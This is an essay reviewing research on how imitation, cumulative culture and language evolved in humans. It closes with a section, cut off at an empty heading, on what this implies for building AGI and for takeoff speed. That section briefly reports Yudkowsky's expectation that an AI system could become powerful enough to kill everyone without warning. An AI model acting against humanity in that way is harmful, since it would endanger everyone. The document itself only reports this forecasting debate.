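In *Why Culture is Common, but Cultural Evolution is Rare*, Boyd and Richerson (1996) proposed that cultural evolution is rare because a capacity for complex imitation is very useful only when there is something complex to copy, and nothing complex accumulates until many individuals have it.

Simpler social learning avoids this start-up problem, but it cannot accumulate improvements. If young hominins (members of the human lineage after it split from the chimpanzee lineage) stay near their elders but work out for themselves how to strike flakes, one individual's improvement is lost because every learner starts from scratch. Learners who copy the technique itself can preserve the improvement. Boyd and Richerson assume that this copying requires extra mental machinery, which reduces survival or reproduction apart from any benefit from copying.

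In the simpler of their two models, a skill adds *D* to an individual's fitness, and a lone learner finds it with probability δ. In each generation, the environment changes with probability γ and makes the old skill useless. An imitator watches one member of the previous generation, copies the skill if that individual has it, and otherwise tries alone. If both ways of learning cost the same, a rare imitator's average advantage is

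δ(1 − γ)(1 − δ)*D*

An imitator's advantage is the product of the chance that the individual it watches has the skill, the chance that the skill is still useful, and the benefit of not relying on its own luck. When everyone imitates, the skill builds up over the generations, and the advantage becomes that product divided by γ + (1 − γ)δ.

Suppose lone learners succeed 5% of the time and the environment changes once in 100 generations. A rare imitator then gains about 5% of *D*, whereas an imitator in a population of imitators gains 79% of *D*. If the machinery for imitation reduces fitness by 20% of *D*, it cannot spread when rare, although natural selection would maintain it once it was common. Boyd and Richerson call this gap an "adaptive valley".

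The valley is shallower if an imitator can watch more than one individual. If it can watch ten, a rare imitator's gain rises to about 38% of *D*, which would offset the fitness penalty of being able to imitate. But this works only if individuals occasionally discover the complete skill on their own. In the second model, each individual can move only a small part of the way towards the best behaviour in a lifetime, so the first imitators would gain little by copying anyone.

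Boyd and Richerson concluded that the capacity probably evolved as a side effect of something else. One candidate is the ability to understand other individuals' beliefs and goals, which would have helped our ancestors predict their companions' behavior long before it helped them copy techniques. Boyd and Richerson doubted that general cleverness was enough, because capuchin monkeys are clever, sociable tool users, yet good laboratory evidence suggested that they did not learn by observation. Horner and Whiten's puzzle-box experiment later showed that chimpanzees are better at imitation than many researchers expected in 1996. Our ancestors may therefore already have had part of the capacity when they split from the chimpanzees' ancestors.

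### A loop between brains and knowledge

Once useful knowledge starts to build up, it can change which genes natural selection favours, and those genes can in turn change culture. This is culture-gene coevolution. Dairy farming, for example, favoured genes for digesting milk in adulthood, which made dairy farming more worthwhile. In *The Cultural Brain Hypothesis*, Muthukrishna, Doebeli and colleagues (2018) apply this idea to the brain. They propose that natural selection enlarged brains to store and manage useful knowledge, whether individuals discovered it alone or learned it from others.

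Their simulation starts with 50 groups of ten individuals, all with small brains and no knowledge. Each individual inherits a brain size, a tendency to learn socially, a tendency to learn from adults other than its parent, and an ability to pick out the most knowledgeable ones. Mutations occasionally alter these traits. Life has four stages:

1. **Birth.** Groups with more knowledge can support more members, and knowledgeable individuals may have more offspring.
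2. **Learning.** A newborn learns from its parent or alone. It may then learn again, either alone or from another adult.
3. **Migration.** One individual in ten moves to another group.
4. **Selection.** Each individual dies or survives to breed, depending on its brain size and knowledge.

A lone learner acquires, on average, a set fraction of what its brain can hold. A social learner acquires a set fraction, called the copying fidelity, of what the adult it copies knows. A larger brain raises an individual's risk of dying before it breeds, and knowledge lowers that risk. Without any knowledge, the risk rises with the square of brain size, from 25% at size 50 to 100% at size 100.

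Muthukrishna and colleagues ran the simulation for 200,000 generations, or roughly five to six million years of human evolution. Most settings produced species that learned mainly alone, but in a narrow range, larger brains and more social learning reinforced each other. Larger brains held more knowledge, which kept more individuals alive and supported larger groups. In larger groups there was more knowledge to copy, so natural selection favoured social learning and still larger brains.

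Four conditions made this more likely. Copying had to be close to 100% accurate if the population began as lone learners, or above about 85% if social learning was already widespread. Individuals had to be good enough at learning alone to create something worth copying, but not so good that copying added little. Knowledge had to improve survival enough to outweigh the disadvantages of the brain needed to hold it. Knowledgeable individuals could have only slightly more offspring than others. When a few of them did most of the breeding, populations lost the variation in social learning that they needed, and often died out.

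The requirement of near-perfect fidelity may be too strict, because Muthukrishna and colleagues deliberately biased the simulation against social learning. Individuals inclined towards it often miss the second round of learning. A more basic limitation is that fidelity is fixed and cannot evolve. The simulation therefore shows what accurate copying could lead to, but not how our ancestors became accurate copiers.

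As evidence, Muthukrishna and colleagues compare correlations across their simulated species with published correlations across real primates. The simulated figures below are for species that learn mainly from others.

| Traits compared | Simulated species | Primates |
|---|---|---|
| Brain size and group size | 0.72 | 0.48 to 0.61 |
| Brain size and social learning | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Brain size and length of juvenile period | 0.17 | 0.61 |
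| Group size and length of juvenile period | 0.22 | 0.57 |

The simulated correlations have the same signs as those observed in primates, but this is a weak test. The primate correlation between brain size and social learning falls to 0.36 after adjusting for the resemblance between related species. The simulated correlations with the juvenile period are positive only when the sample includes species that, like humans, learn almost entirely from others. They disappear among species that rely moderately on social learning, a group in which Muthukrishna and colleagues place capuchins and chimpanzees, so the simulation does not reproduce the pattern in the primates that supply most of the data. The researchers point out that their simulated juvenile period is closer to adolescence, which few species have. Larger brains might also go with larger groups because animals need to keep track of their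 companions.

In *Runaway brain‐culture coevolution as a reason for larger brains*, Markov and Markov (2020) found a similar loop in another simulation. It was more likely when animals learned some behaviours from each other that benefited the individual and some that benefited the group. The loop is therefore plausible under more than one set of assumptions, though neither simulation can show that it happened.

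### Dedicated adaptations or general improvements

Researchers disagree about which genetic changes made people better at copying. Henrich and Tomasello think people evolved adaptations specifically for social learning. In their view, as culture grew, people who were better at imitating, understanding others' intentions and choosing whom to copy left more children, so natural selection improved those abilities in particular.

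Heyes thinks genes supplied more general improvements. *The Cultural Evolution of Cultural Evolution* (Birch and Heyes, 2020) lists larger brains, longer childhoods, better working memory, more self-control and a stronger ability to learn which events go together. Babies are also born inclined to attend to faces and voices, and Heyes adds a more tolerant temperament. On this view, imitation and mindreading (working out what others think and want) are "cognitive gadgets", which children learn from other people much as they later learn to read.

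Birch and Heyes describe how such gadgets could have developed without genes for each of them. At first, children learned skills mainly from their parents, and useful skills spread because families that had them raised more children. Some dolphins in Shark Bay, Western Australia, may be at this stage. Daughters learn from their mothers to wear sponges on their beaks while probing the sea floor, and there is evidence that mothers who do this have more offspring. Human children then began to learn from their parents whom to watch. From about 700,000 years ago, better working memory allowed people to follow explicit rules, such as learning to knap from whoever makes the most symmetrical tools. In a group of 60 or more, a rule like that could lead a learner to an expert whom the parents rarely looked at. Improvements could then spread within a generation, because experts who had them attracted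 more learners. Finally, groups whose members were better at imitation and mindreading attracted migrants, whose children picked up the same skills.

This account makes the start-up problem less serious, because better memory helps a lone learner immediately. However, the order of its last steps is awkward because imitation improves last. A rule can lead a learner to the best knapper, but a small improvement in technique survives only if the learner can copy it. Learners might have managed by studying finished tools and practising for a long time, but Birch and Heyes need that to have preserved quite subtle improvements. Migration also selects for imitation imprecisely, because parents who move to wherever people look healthiest are responding to food and disease as well as to anyone's ability to copy.

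Evidence from child development gives Heyes some support. Research in the 1970s suggested that newborns copy facial expressions, but a large later study found no sign of it. Imitation develops slowly and seems to depend on experiences such as looking in mirrors and having adults imitate the child. Mindreading depends partly on how adults talk to children about thoughts and feelings. Those who think mindreading is inborn point out that it uses particular areas of the brain and that autistic people often find it difficult. Birch and Heyes reply that reading also has its own brain areas and its own disorder, dyslexia, although nobody thinks genes evolved for literacy.

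These findings are strong evidence that the ability to imitate is not complete at birth, but even a dedicated adaptation may need experience to develop. Many songbirds have to hear adults before they can sing properly, yet Boyd and Richerson note that these birds imitate little or nothing else. A general ability to learn would not explain such a narrow talent. Human imitation might likewise depend on both practice and genes that evolved for it.

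Several kinds of evidence could separate the two accounts:

- **Training.** If imitation consists of learned associations, people should be able to learn to answer one movement with a different one about as easily as they learn to copy it. A dedicated adaptation should make copying much easier.
- **Upbringing.** Heyes's account predicts that children whose carers rarely imitate them will be worse at imitation, even if they are otherwise well cared for. If genes do most of the work, the difference should be small.
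- **Genetics.** Gene variants that affected imitation but not memory or general learning would favour Henrich and Tomasello.
- **Apes.** If people regularly imitated young apes, Heyes would expect the apes to become better imitators, within the limits of their memory. Little or no improvement would favour a dedicated human adaptation.

Herrmann and colleagues' toddlers performed unevenly on social and physical tests, which fits dedicated adaptations more easily than general improvements. But the toddlers had already spent more than two years with people who talked to them and imitated them. Richerson and Boyd (2020), in *The human life history is adapted to exploit the adaptive advantages*, also cite evidence that species which learn more from others tend to learn more on their own, possibly because both kinds of learning draw on the same mental resources. Richerson and Boyd are proponents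 of the cultural niche account, and this evidence brings their position considerably closer to Heyes's.

### When accumulation began

If cumulative culture drove the growth of the human brain, it should have begun before most of that growth. The best-known estimate of when it began comes from stone tools. In *3.3 million years of stone tool complexity suggests that cumulative culture began*, Paige and Perreault (2024) compared the number of steps needed to make ancient tools with the number individuals can manage without cumulative culture. They based the second number on the tools of other primates, experiments with inexperienced human knappers, and random flaking. It ranged from one to six steps, according to ASU News' *ASU study points to origin of cumulative culture in human evolution* (2024).

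The oldest tools, from 3.3 to 1.8 million years ago, took two to four steps to make, according to Scientific American's *Humans Started Passing Down Knowledge to Future Generations 600,000 Years Ago*. Tools took four to seven steps from then until about 600,000 years ago, and five to 18 after that. Neanderthal tools took nine to 13, so cumulative culture may be older than the split between Neanderthals and modern humans.

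Other archaeological evidence points to roughly the same period. *Shared intentionality, reason-giving and the evolution of human culture* places the earliest evidence between 750,000 and 125,000 years ago, when people fixed stone points to wooden shafts and made late Acheulian tools (the last phase of a long handaxe tradition) that were difficult to make. *Late Acheulian stone-working by the riverbank* draws a similar conclusion from handaxes at Jaljulia, in Israel, on which toolmakers prepared the surface before removing a particular flake.

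However, these dates show when cumulative culture becomes visible in stone, which may be long after it began. Mesoudi told Scientific American that ropes, nets and wooden structures could be older and have left no trace. Counting steps also misses improvements that make a technique simpler. *Complexity and technological evolution* disputes whether the studies usually cited as evidence of rising technological complexity show it.

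The baseline may also be too high for early hominins. Inexperienced knappers today have modern brains and have used knives since childhood, whereas untrained chimpanzees have failed to make flakes even when they had the materials and a reason to. A four-step tool might therefore have been beyond any single hominin two million years ago. Key, Williams and colleagues (2025), in *A continuous record of early human stone tool production*, found no gap in the record of Africa's earliest widespread tool tradition long enough to suggest that hominins had lost the knowledge. Unbroken teaching or copying would produce such a record, but so would frequent reinvention.

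According to Richerson and Boyd, hominin brains grew fairly steadily during the Pleistocene, which began about 2.6 million years ago, and by 600,000 years ago some were more than twice the size of a chimpanzee's. If cumulative culture began close to Paige and Perreault's date of 600,000 years ago, it cannot have caused the early growth, though it may have driven the later part. This order fits the simulation, in which brains first grow because they help individuals learn alone, and Heyes's account of general improvements. It counts against the idea that a talent for imitation came first and everything else followed. However, Richerson and Boyd think important parts of human culture were already developing around two million years ago, and warn that the fossil record is too poor to settle the exact sequence.

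### How much of the imitator apes already had

Apes already had much of what cultural accumulation requires. The last common ancestor of humans and chimpanzees was probably a tool user, according to *Searching for the earliest archaeological record*. Chimpanzees can imitate, and they can sustain traditions such as nut-cracking for thousands of years. *The growing methodological toolkit for identifying and studying social learning and culture* reports that capuchins have cracked nuts with stones for more than 3,000 years. Neither tradition has developed into anything like human toolmaking, so natural selection had to supply more than the ability to learn from others.

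Apes did not pass on skills reliably enough for culture to accumulate over long periods, because they copy more selectively than people, teach one another less and probably have less working memory. Young chimpanzees also learn their most important feeding skills almost entirely from their mothers, whereas children can compare many adults and learn from the best. Language may have been the most important ability that apes lacked.

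Better learners also needed other people to feed them during childhood. Richerson and Boyd describe a limit on brain size above which a species breeds too slowly to survive. Humans exceeded this limit because fathers, grandmothers and others help mothers with food and childcare. The shortest interval between human births is nearly half that of other apes, despite our larger brains and longer childhoods.

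Natural selection did not have to produce individuals who could invent a whole technology alone, so the claim that evolution mainly had to produce good imitators is partly right. But apes could already imitate to some extent, and the changes that turned such an ape into a human probably included better memory, a longer childhood and a more cooperative way of life. Early hominins also had to be inventive enough to give imitators something worth copying. Nobody yet knows whether they needed genes specifically for imitation as well.

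## Language versus social learning in general as the key adaptation

Language is an obvious candidate for what apes lacked, but researchers disagree about what it did for our ancestors. It may have made individuals better at thinking, or it may have helped them pass on what they knew. It may also have come late, after simpler kinds of social learning had already built up much of our ancestors' capability. *Language is primarily a tool for communication rather than thought* (Fedorenko, Piantadosi and Gibson, 2024) puts the origin of language anywhere between 100,000 and a million years ago, a range too wide to settle the matter.

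### Four hypotheses

The linguists Noam Chomsky and Robert Berwick argue that language began as an instrument of thought. They think its core is an operation called Merge, which joins two items into a unit that can itself be joined to something else. "Five" joins "apples", and "five apples" joins "ate". Repeating the operation produces an unlimited number of structured thoughts. In their view, the first person with Merge could have planned and reasoned better even with nobody to talk to, and speech came later as a way to express the results. *Why language really is not a communication system* reaches a similar conclusion, partly on the grounds that language gives speakers so many opportunities to cheat that it is hard to see how it could have evolved for communication.

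Tomasello argues that language grew out of cooperation. On his view, our ancestors first became able to share attention and intentions, then communicated by pointing and miming, and later developed language. Someone who points at a tree could mean its fruit, a bees' nest or a leopard, but two people looking for honey together both know it means the nest. Babies develop these abilities in roughly the same order. Birch and Heyes think the early stages may have required less understanding of other minds. A child can learn whom to watch by tracking where its parents look, without any idea of what they are thinking.

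*The origins of language in teaching* (Laland, 2016) argues that language evolved for teaching relatives. Telling a child that the red berries are poisonous is easier and more accurate than conveying it any other way. Speech also lets people teach about things that are not present. Laland tests this idea against seven things a theory should explain: why early language was honest, why speakers helped listeners, what use a handful of words would have been, how words got their meanings, why language became so general, why only humans have it, and why children have to learn it.

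The idea that language evolved for teaching relatives meets most of these criteria. Parents gain nothing by misleading their children about berries, which answers the worry about cheating. "Dig here" is useful even to someone who knows very few other words, and pointing makes its meaning clear. New tools and foods need new words, so a fixed set of inborn calls would not be enough. The idea explains less well why only humans have language. Laland says language evolved only in humans because only humans taught extensively, and that cumulative culture made this teaching worthwhile. If so, something else must have started the accumulation.

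Birch and Heyes think fairly simple social learning started cumulative culture, and that even explicit rules about whom to copy may not have required language. Some experiments support them. In one described in *Cognitive requirements of cumulative culture*, people built weight-bearing devices from clay and reeds. The devices improved along chains of people who copied their predecessors' methods without being taught. They did not improve when people saw only the finished devices, but those people also didn't know how well the devices had performed.

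### Teaching people to make stone tools

Morgan, Uomini and colleagues (2015), in *Experimental evidence for the co-evolution of hominin tool-making teaching and language*, compared several ways of passing on the earliest widespread stone technology, the Oldowan. Their 184 participants were students at the University of St Andrews. Each had five minutes to learn how to strike flakes from a flint core with a granite hammerstone, then up to 20 minutes to make as many good flakes as possible. Most then acted as tutor to the next person in a chain of up to five or ten, and a trained experimenter taught the first. There were five conditions:

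- **Reverse engineering.** The learner saw only the flakes that the tutor had made.
- **Imitation or emulation.** The learner also watched the tutor at work, but the two could not interact.
- **Basic teaching.** The tutor could also slow down, turn to give a clear view and adjust the learner's grip.
- **Gestural teaching.** The two could also use any gestures, but no sounds.
- **Verbal teaching.** They could also speak.

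The table gives estimates for the first learner in each chain. The quality score combines a flake's weight, size and length of cutting edge.

| Condition | Usable flakes | Total quality | Flakes that were usable | Blows that produced a usable flake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reverse engineering | 15.8 | 13.0 | 55% | 3% |
| Imitation or emulation | 18.3 | 15.7 | 58% | 4% |
| Basic teaching | 19.6 | 15.4 | 72% | 6% |
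| Gestural teaching | 21.7 | 19.8 | 72% | 7% |
| Verbal teaching | 25.2 | 23.6 | 73% | 10% |

Compared with reverse engineering, verbal teaching raised the number of usable flakes by 60% and total quality by about 80%. Watching a tutor made little clear difference. However, the largest rise in the proportion of usable flakes came with basic teaching, which involves no language.

The benefits were gone by the fifth learner, when performance was similar in all five conditions. Tutors further along the verbal chains said less, and more of what they said was wrong. Information about the angle for striking the core was lost quickly, while advice about where to strike lasted longer. Morgan and colleagues blame the five-minute lessons and concede that the conditions might have converged if people had had longer to learn. Most of Snyder and colleagues' participants made a cutting tool without lessons,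 so teaching may mainly save time, though that matters a great deal to someone who depends on the tool for food.

Morgan and colleagues infer that toolmaking favoured better teaching and eventually language. The steady improvement across conditions fits this, because each small advance in communication would have brought some benefit. But the experiment shows what helps modern students, who have talked all their lives, and a present benefit need not be the reason an ability evolved. Oldowan tools also changed little for about 700,000 years, which is puzzling if they favoured better communication all that time. Morgan and colleagues suggest that communication did improve, but that better tools also required other abilities, such as more complex planning. That is possible, but their experiment does not test it.

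### What speech can and cannot pass on

Morgan and colleagues added speech to gesture, so they could not measure the effect of speech alone. In *Speech, stone tool-making and the evolution of language*, Cataldo, Migliano and Vinicius (2018) gave 71 students either five minutes of instruction in stone tool-making, through speech, gesture or both, or no instruction. Students taught through speech alone made 3.3 usable flakes on average, compared with 4.3 for no instruction, 5.8 for gesture alone and 5.6 for both. Speech alone was no better than no instruction on any of the study's four measures.

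Cataldo and colleagues also found no significant benefit from adding speech to gesture. But only 11 people received both, and their flakes had the highest average quality, so the experiment could have missed a modest benefit. Cataldo and colleagues say that Morgan and colleagues' verbal group did not significantly outperform the gestural group on any single measure either, while Morgan and colleagues report strong evidence of an advantage across all six measures. Both can be true because a small but consistent advantage may become clear only when the measures are combined.

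Cataldo and colleagues summarise two older experiments in which 24 and 20 people were taught harder techniques. Speech did not improve the main products in either experiment. In the experiment on handaxes, people who received spoken instruction produced worse flakes. Morgan and colleagues point out that these people had followed their instructor's technique more closely but lacked the skill to make it work.

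Lombao, Guardiola and Mosquera (2017), in *Teaching to make stone tools*, measured novices' grasp of a method separately from their manual skill. They gave 30 novices identical blocks and asked them to copy an expert who turned the block over after each flake and struck the scar left by the last one. Ten could only watch, ten also received gestures, and ten also received spoken instruction. While the expert worked beside them, the watchers used the method for 6% of their flakes, the gesture group for 59% and the speech group for 80%. When the novices worked alone, the figures fell to 2%, 5% and 53%. Speech had given learners a rule they could remember, but it had not clearly improved their manual skill, since the gesture and speech groups did not differ significantly in how much stone they removed per blow.

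Stone knapping takes long practice that words cannot replace, much as describing how to ride a bicycle doesn't teach a child to ride one. Stout and Hecht, quoted in the cerebellum review *Consensus Paper*, write that a teacher cannot directly communicate as facts how the force and position of a blow relate to the shape of the core.

Speech has the advantage over demonstration when there is nothing to watch. A parent can describe last year's drought or a waterhole two days' walk away. Speech also conveys prohibitions and the reasons for customs, both of which are very hard to demonstrate. A Fijian woman who noticed that pregnant women never ate a certain fish could not tell by watching whether the fish was forbidden or merely scarce.

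Some visible things are easier to put into words than others. *Communicating Compositional Patterns* reports that people describe a pattern more accurately when it breaks down into simpler ones. Language seems to work best when the speaker can divide the subject into parts and name them. Morgan and colleagues suggest that a label such as "platform angle" helps a learner notice part of the task and then teach it to others, although their chains of learners quickly lost exactly this information.

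How much people use speech for practical teaching is less clear. Laland says that almost all teaching in human societies involves language. Cataldo and colleagues reply that hunter-gatherers hardly ever discuss technical matters, and that the Ju/'hoansi of southern Africa spend 80% of their evening conversation on social topics and stories. The disagreement is partly about what counts as teaching. Laland includes any help that leads to learning, even a brief "not that one". Stories can also teach someone where lions hunt or how to treat a cousin.

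### A language that children built

The first users of Nicaraguan Sign Language could not have learned its grammar from others, because the grammar did not yet exist. *The organization of verb meaning in Lengua de Señas Nicaragüense (LSN)* reports that deaf Nicaraguans had little contact with each other before the 1970s. A school in Managua then brought them together, and by 1983 it had 251 deaf pupils. Their teachers concentrated on lip-reading in Spanish. *Birth of a Language in the Backlands of Brazil* describes how the children developed shared signs on the school bus and in the playground.

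Gagne and Coppola note that the first pupils, like isolated homesigners, had no sign language to copy. But the pupils had a whole community that relied on the same signs, while a homesigner's hearing relatives use the gestures only with the homesigner.

Later groups of children made the language more systematic. Senghas, Kita and Ozyürek (2004), in *Children creating core properties of language*, showed signers a cartoon in which a cat that has swallowed a bowling ball wobbles down a steep road. The 30 signers were in three equal groups, who had learned to sign before 1984, from 1984 to 1993, or after 1993 (HealthDay, *Kids Give Language Its Shape*). Hearing people and most of the first group showed the wobble and the descent in a single movement. Later learners increasingly used a separate sign for each, one after the other. These signs look less like the event, but signers can reuse them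 to describe a cat wobbling up a hill or walking down it.

The change was gradual. A later reanalysis, summarised in the Language Evolution and Computation Bibliography, found that the earliest signers and homesigners often used an intermediate form, in which they made the combined movement and added a separate sign for the wobble or the descent.

Children evidently bring a strong ability to find or create structure in what they see, which fits Chomsky's emphasis on what is inborn. But no single child produced the language. The first signers still used older forms as adults, which suggests that much of the change happened when new children learned the language. Cultural transmission therefore plays a large part in creating grammar.

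### Why languages become easier to learn

The linguist Simon Kirby and his colleagues study this process, which they call iterated learning, where each person learns a behaviour from someone who learned it the same way. *The Cultural Evolution of Structured Languages in an Open‐Ended, Continuous World* describes their best-known experiment, from 2008. They invented 27 random words for 27 moving images, which combined three shapes, three colours and three kinds of motion. One participant studied the language and then typed words for a selection of images. Those answers, mistakes included, became the language the next participant studied.

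In the computer simulations that preceded this experiment, learners meet only some of the language and have to work out the rest, which *Self domestication and the evolution of language* calls a bottleneck. Suppose a learner sees 14 of the 27 words. If the words are random, the learner can only guess the other 13, and the originals are lost. If each word instead combines a part for the shape, a part for the colour and a part for the motion, there are only nine parts to learn. A random selection of 14 words will include all nine more than 99% of the time, so the learner can rebuild the unseen words. Regular patterns therefore outlast arbitrary ones without anyone trying to improve the language.

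A useful language has to let people tell meanings apart as well as be easy to learn, because the easiest language to learn would have one word for everything. *Amount of Learning and Signal Stability Modulate Emergence of Structure and Iconicity* reports that artificial languages become both easier to learn and more systematic when participants pass them through a bottleneck and also use them to communicate.

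Participants in such experiments already speak a language with grammar, so they may be reproducing what they know. Cornish, Dale and colleagues (2017) partly address this problem in *Sequence Memory Constraints Give Rise to Language-Like Structure through Iterated Learning* by asking people to memorise meaningless sequences. Reusable chunks still emerged as the sequences passed from person to person. Limits on memory may therefore account for some of the structure of language, although these participants also already spoke one.

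If languages adapt to their learners, humans did not have to evolve an inborn rule for every feature of grammar. Language would then be partly a product of cumulative culture, as well as a possible cause of it.

### Thinking without language

Aphasia, the loss of language through brain damage, directly tests whether adults need language to think. Fedorenko and colleagues describe people with severe aphasia who struggle with both words and grammar but can still do mathematics, plan, reason about causes and work out what others believe. Similarly, brain scans of healthy people show that the areas that respond when they understand or produce language respond little when they solve logic problems, read computer code or think about other minds.

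Conversely, people with Williams syndrome or Down syndrome can have intellectual disabilities but nearly typical language, so fluency does not guarantee good reasoning.

Researchers have found that making Acheulean tools activates brain regions linked to language, and *The co-evolution of hominins and Stone Age culture* cites this as support for the idea that toolmaking and language evolved together. Work by Fedorenko and colleagues gives reason for caution, because language areas lie very close to areas with quite different functions, and researchers who examine only broad regions of a brain scan can mistake one for the other.

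Fedorenko and colleagues also argue that languages look designed for communication. Common words tend to be short, and in a sample of 37 languages, words that depend on each other are closer together than they would be in random orders. Chomsky has cited ambiguity as evidence against this view, since an ambiguous sentence may mislead a listener. Fedorenko and colleagues reply that listeners usually know the meaning from context, so speakers can save effort by reusing short words. Thoughts do not seem ambiguous to the person who has them, so a language designed for thought would have no obvious need for ambiguity.

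In *Language Is a “Quite Useless” Tool*, Watumull (2024) objects that Fedorenko and colleagues never define language, thought or communication. He overstates this, since they give working descriptions of language and thought. His more serious objections are that the location of brain activity reveals little about what language is for, and that putting an idea into words helps to create it. Many people find that they understand an argument only after trying to write it down, but this shows that language can improve some thinking, not that thinking depends on it. Watumull also treats language as an abstract operation inside the mind. A defender of this view could say that aphasia destroys access to words but leaves the operation intact, but would then need to explain how anyone could detect the loss of the operation itself.

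Some people in Chomsky's tradition do not think that structured thought depends on language. *Generative Grammar* argues that people share much of their structured thought with other species, and that language expresses it.

A better objection is that adults with aphasia had decades of language before they lost it, so language may be necessary to build certain abilities even if people can later use them without it. Fedorenko and colleagues answer that language and reasoning already use separate brain systems in young children, and that some deaf people who grew up without language can still learn mathematics and reason about causes. They accept that growing up without language is harmful and delays some kinds of reasoning. The homesigners' trouble with exact numbers and the Nicaraguan signers' trouble with false beliefs fit this answer fairly well, since a person can be capable of a kind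 of thinking and still need other people's words or symbols to learn it.

The evidence therefore counts against the claim that adults think in language, and more weakly against the claim that language began as a tool for thought. Fedorenko and colleagues avoid strong claims about its origins because an ability can evolve for one purpose and later serve another.

### A learner that receives only language

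The four hypotheses make different predictions about a learner that receives sentences but no demonstrations, companions or physical practice. Language models trained only on text come close to being such learners. If Chomsky and Berwick are right that sentences are the output of a mental operation, the learner would have to possess that operation already or reconstruct it. If it succeeded, structured thought should follow. The evidence from aphasia and brain scans suggests that the learner could instead speak fluently but reason badly.

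If Tomasello's hypothesis is right, the learner could discover which words go together but would often misjudge what speakers meant, especially when they left out something that everyone present could see.

Laland's hypothesis is the most encouraging for learning from language. If language evolved as a way to pass on knowledge with little effort, a learner should gain a great deal from it, above all facts, rules and reasons. However, in his account, early speakers gave words meaning by pointing and demonstrating, so a learner without access to these would need another way to connect words with things.

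If early humans passed on skills mostly through general imitation, they may never have put much of their practical knowledge into words. Someone who learned only from language would then know many instructions but be unable to carry them out, like the students in Cataldo and colleagues' study, who listened to an expert for five minutes and made no better stone flakes than people who had been told nothing.

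## From human origins to the difficulty of AGI

If people get most of their abilities from what others already know, a machine that could learn from people might become very capable without anyone having to replicate human evolution. This suggests that AGI may be easier to build, though it doesn't address whether AGI would be safe. But the cultural account can also be read to mean that a single human-level mind achieves little by itself. A related dispute is whether the rapid rise of humans is a reason to expect AI to improve just as suddenly.

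### The optimistic argument

The argument runs as follows:

1. Most of the human advantage over other apes is cultural.
2. Genes therefore had to supply only a modest change to an ape.
3. Machine learning can supply a learner comparable to the one that resulted.
4. The culture already exists as data from which such a learner can learn.
5. AGI is therefore easier to build than evolution's long search suggests.

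Henrich holds a strong version of the first premise. Clarke and Heyes (2016), who are sympathetic to his view, summarise it in *The swashbuckling anthropologist* as the claim that humans dominate other animals because of the technological and social products of cumulative culture, not because individuals are smart. The word "most" in the premise is hard to define if brains and culture each make the other more useful, but the argument doesn't need it. It requires only that a learner not much cleverer than an ape could become as competent as an educated adult if given access to human culture.

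The second premise is shakier. The genetic changes probably included better memory and a longer childhood as well as better copying, and Henrich's *How Culture Made Us Uniquely Human* describes genes and culture as interacting for over a million years. Even if the changes were modest, they were changes to an ape, and nervous systems had already been evolving for something like 600 million years when the human and chimpanzee lineages separated six or seven million years ago. Culture could explain every difference between people and chimpanzees and still leave about 99% of the evolutionary search unexplained.

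The argument therefore depends most on the third premise. Machine learning has to provide a substitute for what apes already had, as well as for whatever made humans different. It may not need to copy apes closely, since a system that learns from text doesn't need to climb or digest food. In Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021), a written discussion between two researchers who disagree about how AI will develop, Eliezer Yudkowsky calls chimpanzees "insanely complicated" and expects AGI long before anyone tries to build anything that complicated.

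The fourth premise holds for what people have written down, but it is doubtful for skills like stone knapping, which people pass on mainly through practice. Current language models are a direct test of the third and fourth premises.

Evolution's success is a poor guide to how hard it is to produce intelligence, because people can ask the question only on a planet where intelligence evolved. They would see that evolution had succeeded whether success was nearly certain or happened on one suitable planet in a billion. The optimistic argument about AGI is safer if it rests on what machine learning can do than on how easily intelligence seems to have evolved.

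### What one mind adds

The opposite reading starts from the same evidence. Franklin's men were as intelligent as the Inuit but starved among them. If individual intelligence achieves so little without the right cultural knowledge, a machine with human-level intelligence should not be very impressive either. Even if it absorbed everything people know, it would resemble an extremely well-read professional and would still have to make new discoveries at an individual's pace. Scientific progress has come from very many people building on each other's results.

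The two readings are compatible because the optimistic one is about how hard it is to build a machine that can do what educated people do, while the other is about how far the machine would then surpass them. A system that had learned all the physics known in 1900 would have been highly competent, but it might have been no more likely to discover relativity than any particular physicist of the time.

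Once developers have trained an AI system, they can run many copies that work at the same time and exchange what they find. This weakens the opposite reading, which assumes that there would be only one such mind. A thousand copies could accomplish far more than one, but probably less than a thousand different scientists, because the copies would tend to have the same ideas and make the same mistakes. Derex and Boyd's groups ran into a similar problem when everyone could see everyone else's work and settled on one line of development.

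### The jump from chimpanzees to humans

Forecasters use "takeoff" for the period in which AI goes from roughly human abilities to far greater ones. Paul Christiano, the other party to the 2021 discussion, expects a takeoff that is fast by ordinary standards but continuous. His test for this is whether world economic output doubles over some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. Yudkowsky expects no such warning and thinks growth could stay near its usual rate until an AI system becomes powerful enough to kill everyone.

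Yudkowsky argues that some small changes to a mind make it capable in many new areas at once, and that AI developers may come across such a change. One of his main examples is the rise of humans. He says that chimpanzees have at least 95% of humans' "brain tech" but less than 10% of humans' environmental impact. Natural selection can add only a limited number of genes in the time available, so he infers that the change from ape to human was fairly small. It still produced a mind that could eventually design nuclear power plants, even though selection had favoured that mind for chipping handaxes and outwitting other people.

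He rejects the assumption that a nearly finished technology should have nearly the full effect. AlphaGo, the program that reached the top human level at the board game Go, added little to earlier AI technology, but its playing strength was far ahead of the trend. He also says that nobody launched a cryptocurrency a year before Bitcoin with 95% of its ideas and 10% of its transactions.

The chimpanzee argument depends most on the assumption that the change in the brain produced the gain. Yudkowsky allows that people needed "some added cognitive tech that didn't require new brainware" to get from handaxes to power plants, and elsewhere he gives written language and science as examples of cognitive innovations. On the cultural account, such additions produced most of the gain. People with essentially modern brains lived by foraging for well over 100,000 years before anyone farmed, and nuclear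 power followed about 10,000 years later. To isolate the genetic change, one would have to compare the chimpanzee with Tomasello's child on the desert island instead of with a nuclear engineer, and that difference might be much smaller.

However, accumulation can begin abruptly. Yudkowsky gives the example of a nuclear pile in which each neutron releases, on average, either 0.999 or 1.001 others. If the pile starts with 1,000 neutrons, then after 10,000 rounds it has fewer than one left at 0.999 and about 22 million at 1.001. Similarly, a small improvement in how well people copy each other can turn a skill that would have died out into one that spreads, even if it barely improves anyone's reasoning.

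The cultural account thus still includes a jump in human capability but gives it a different cause. It even suggests how AI could advance faster than people did. After people became good imitators, it took many generations to build up a body of knowledge worth imitating, whereas an AI system that became able to use human culture would have all of it available immediately. The main reason to doubt this is that language models have trained on human text from the start. Their ability to use it may improve gradually, and developers can see each partial improvement.

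### What natural selection favoured

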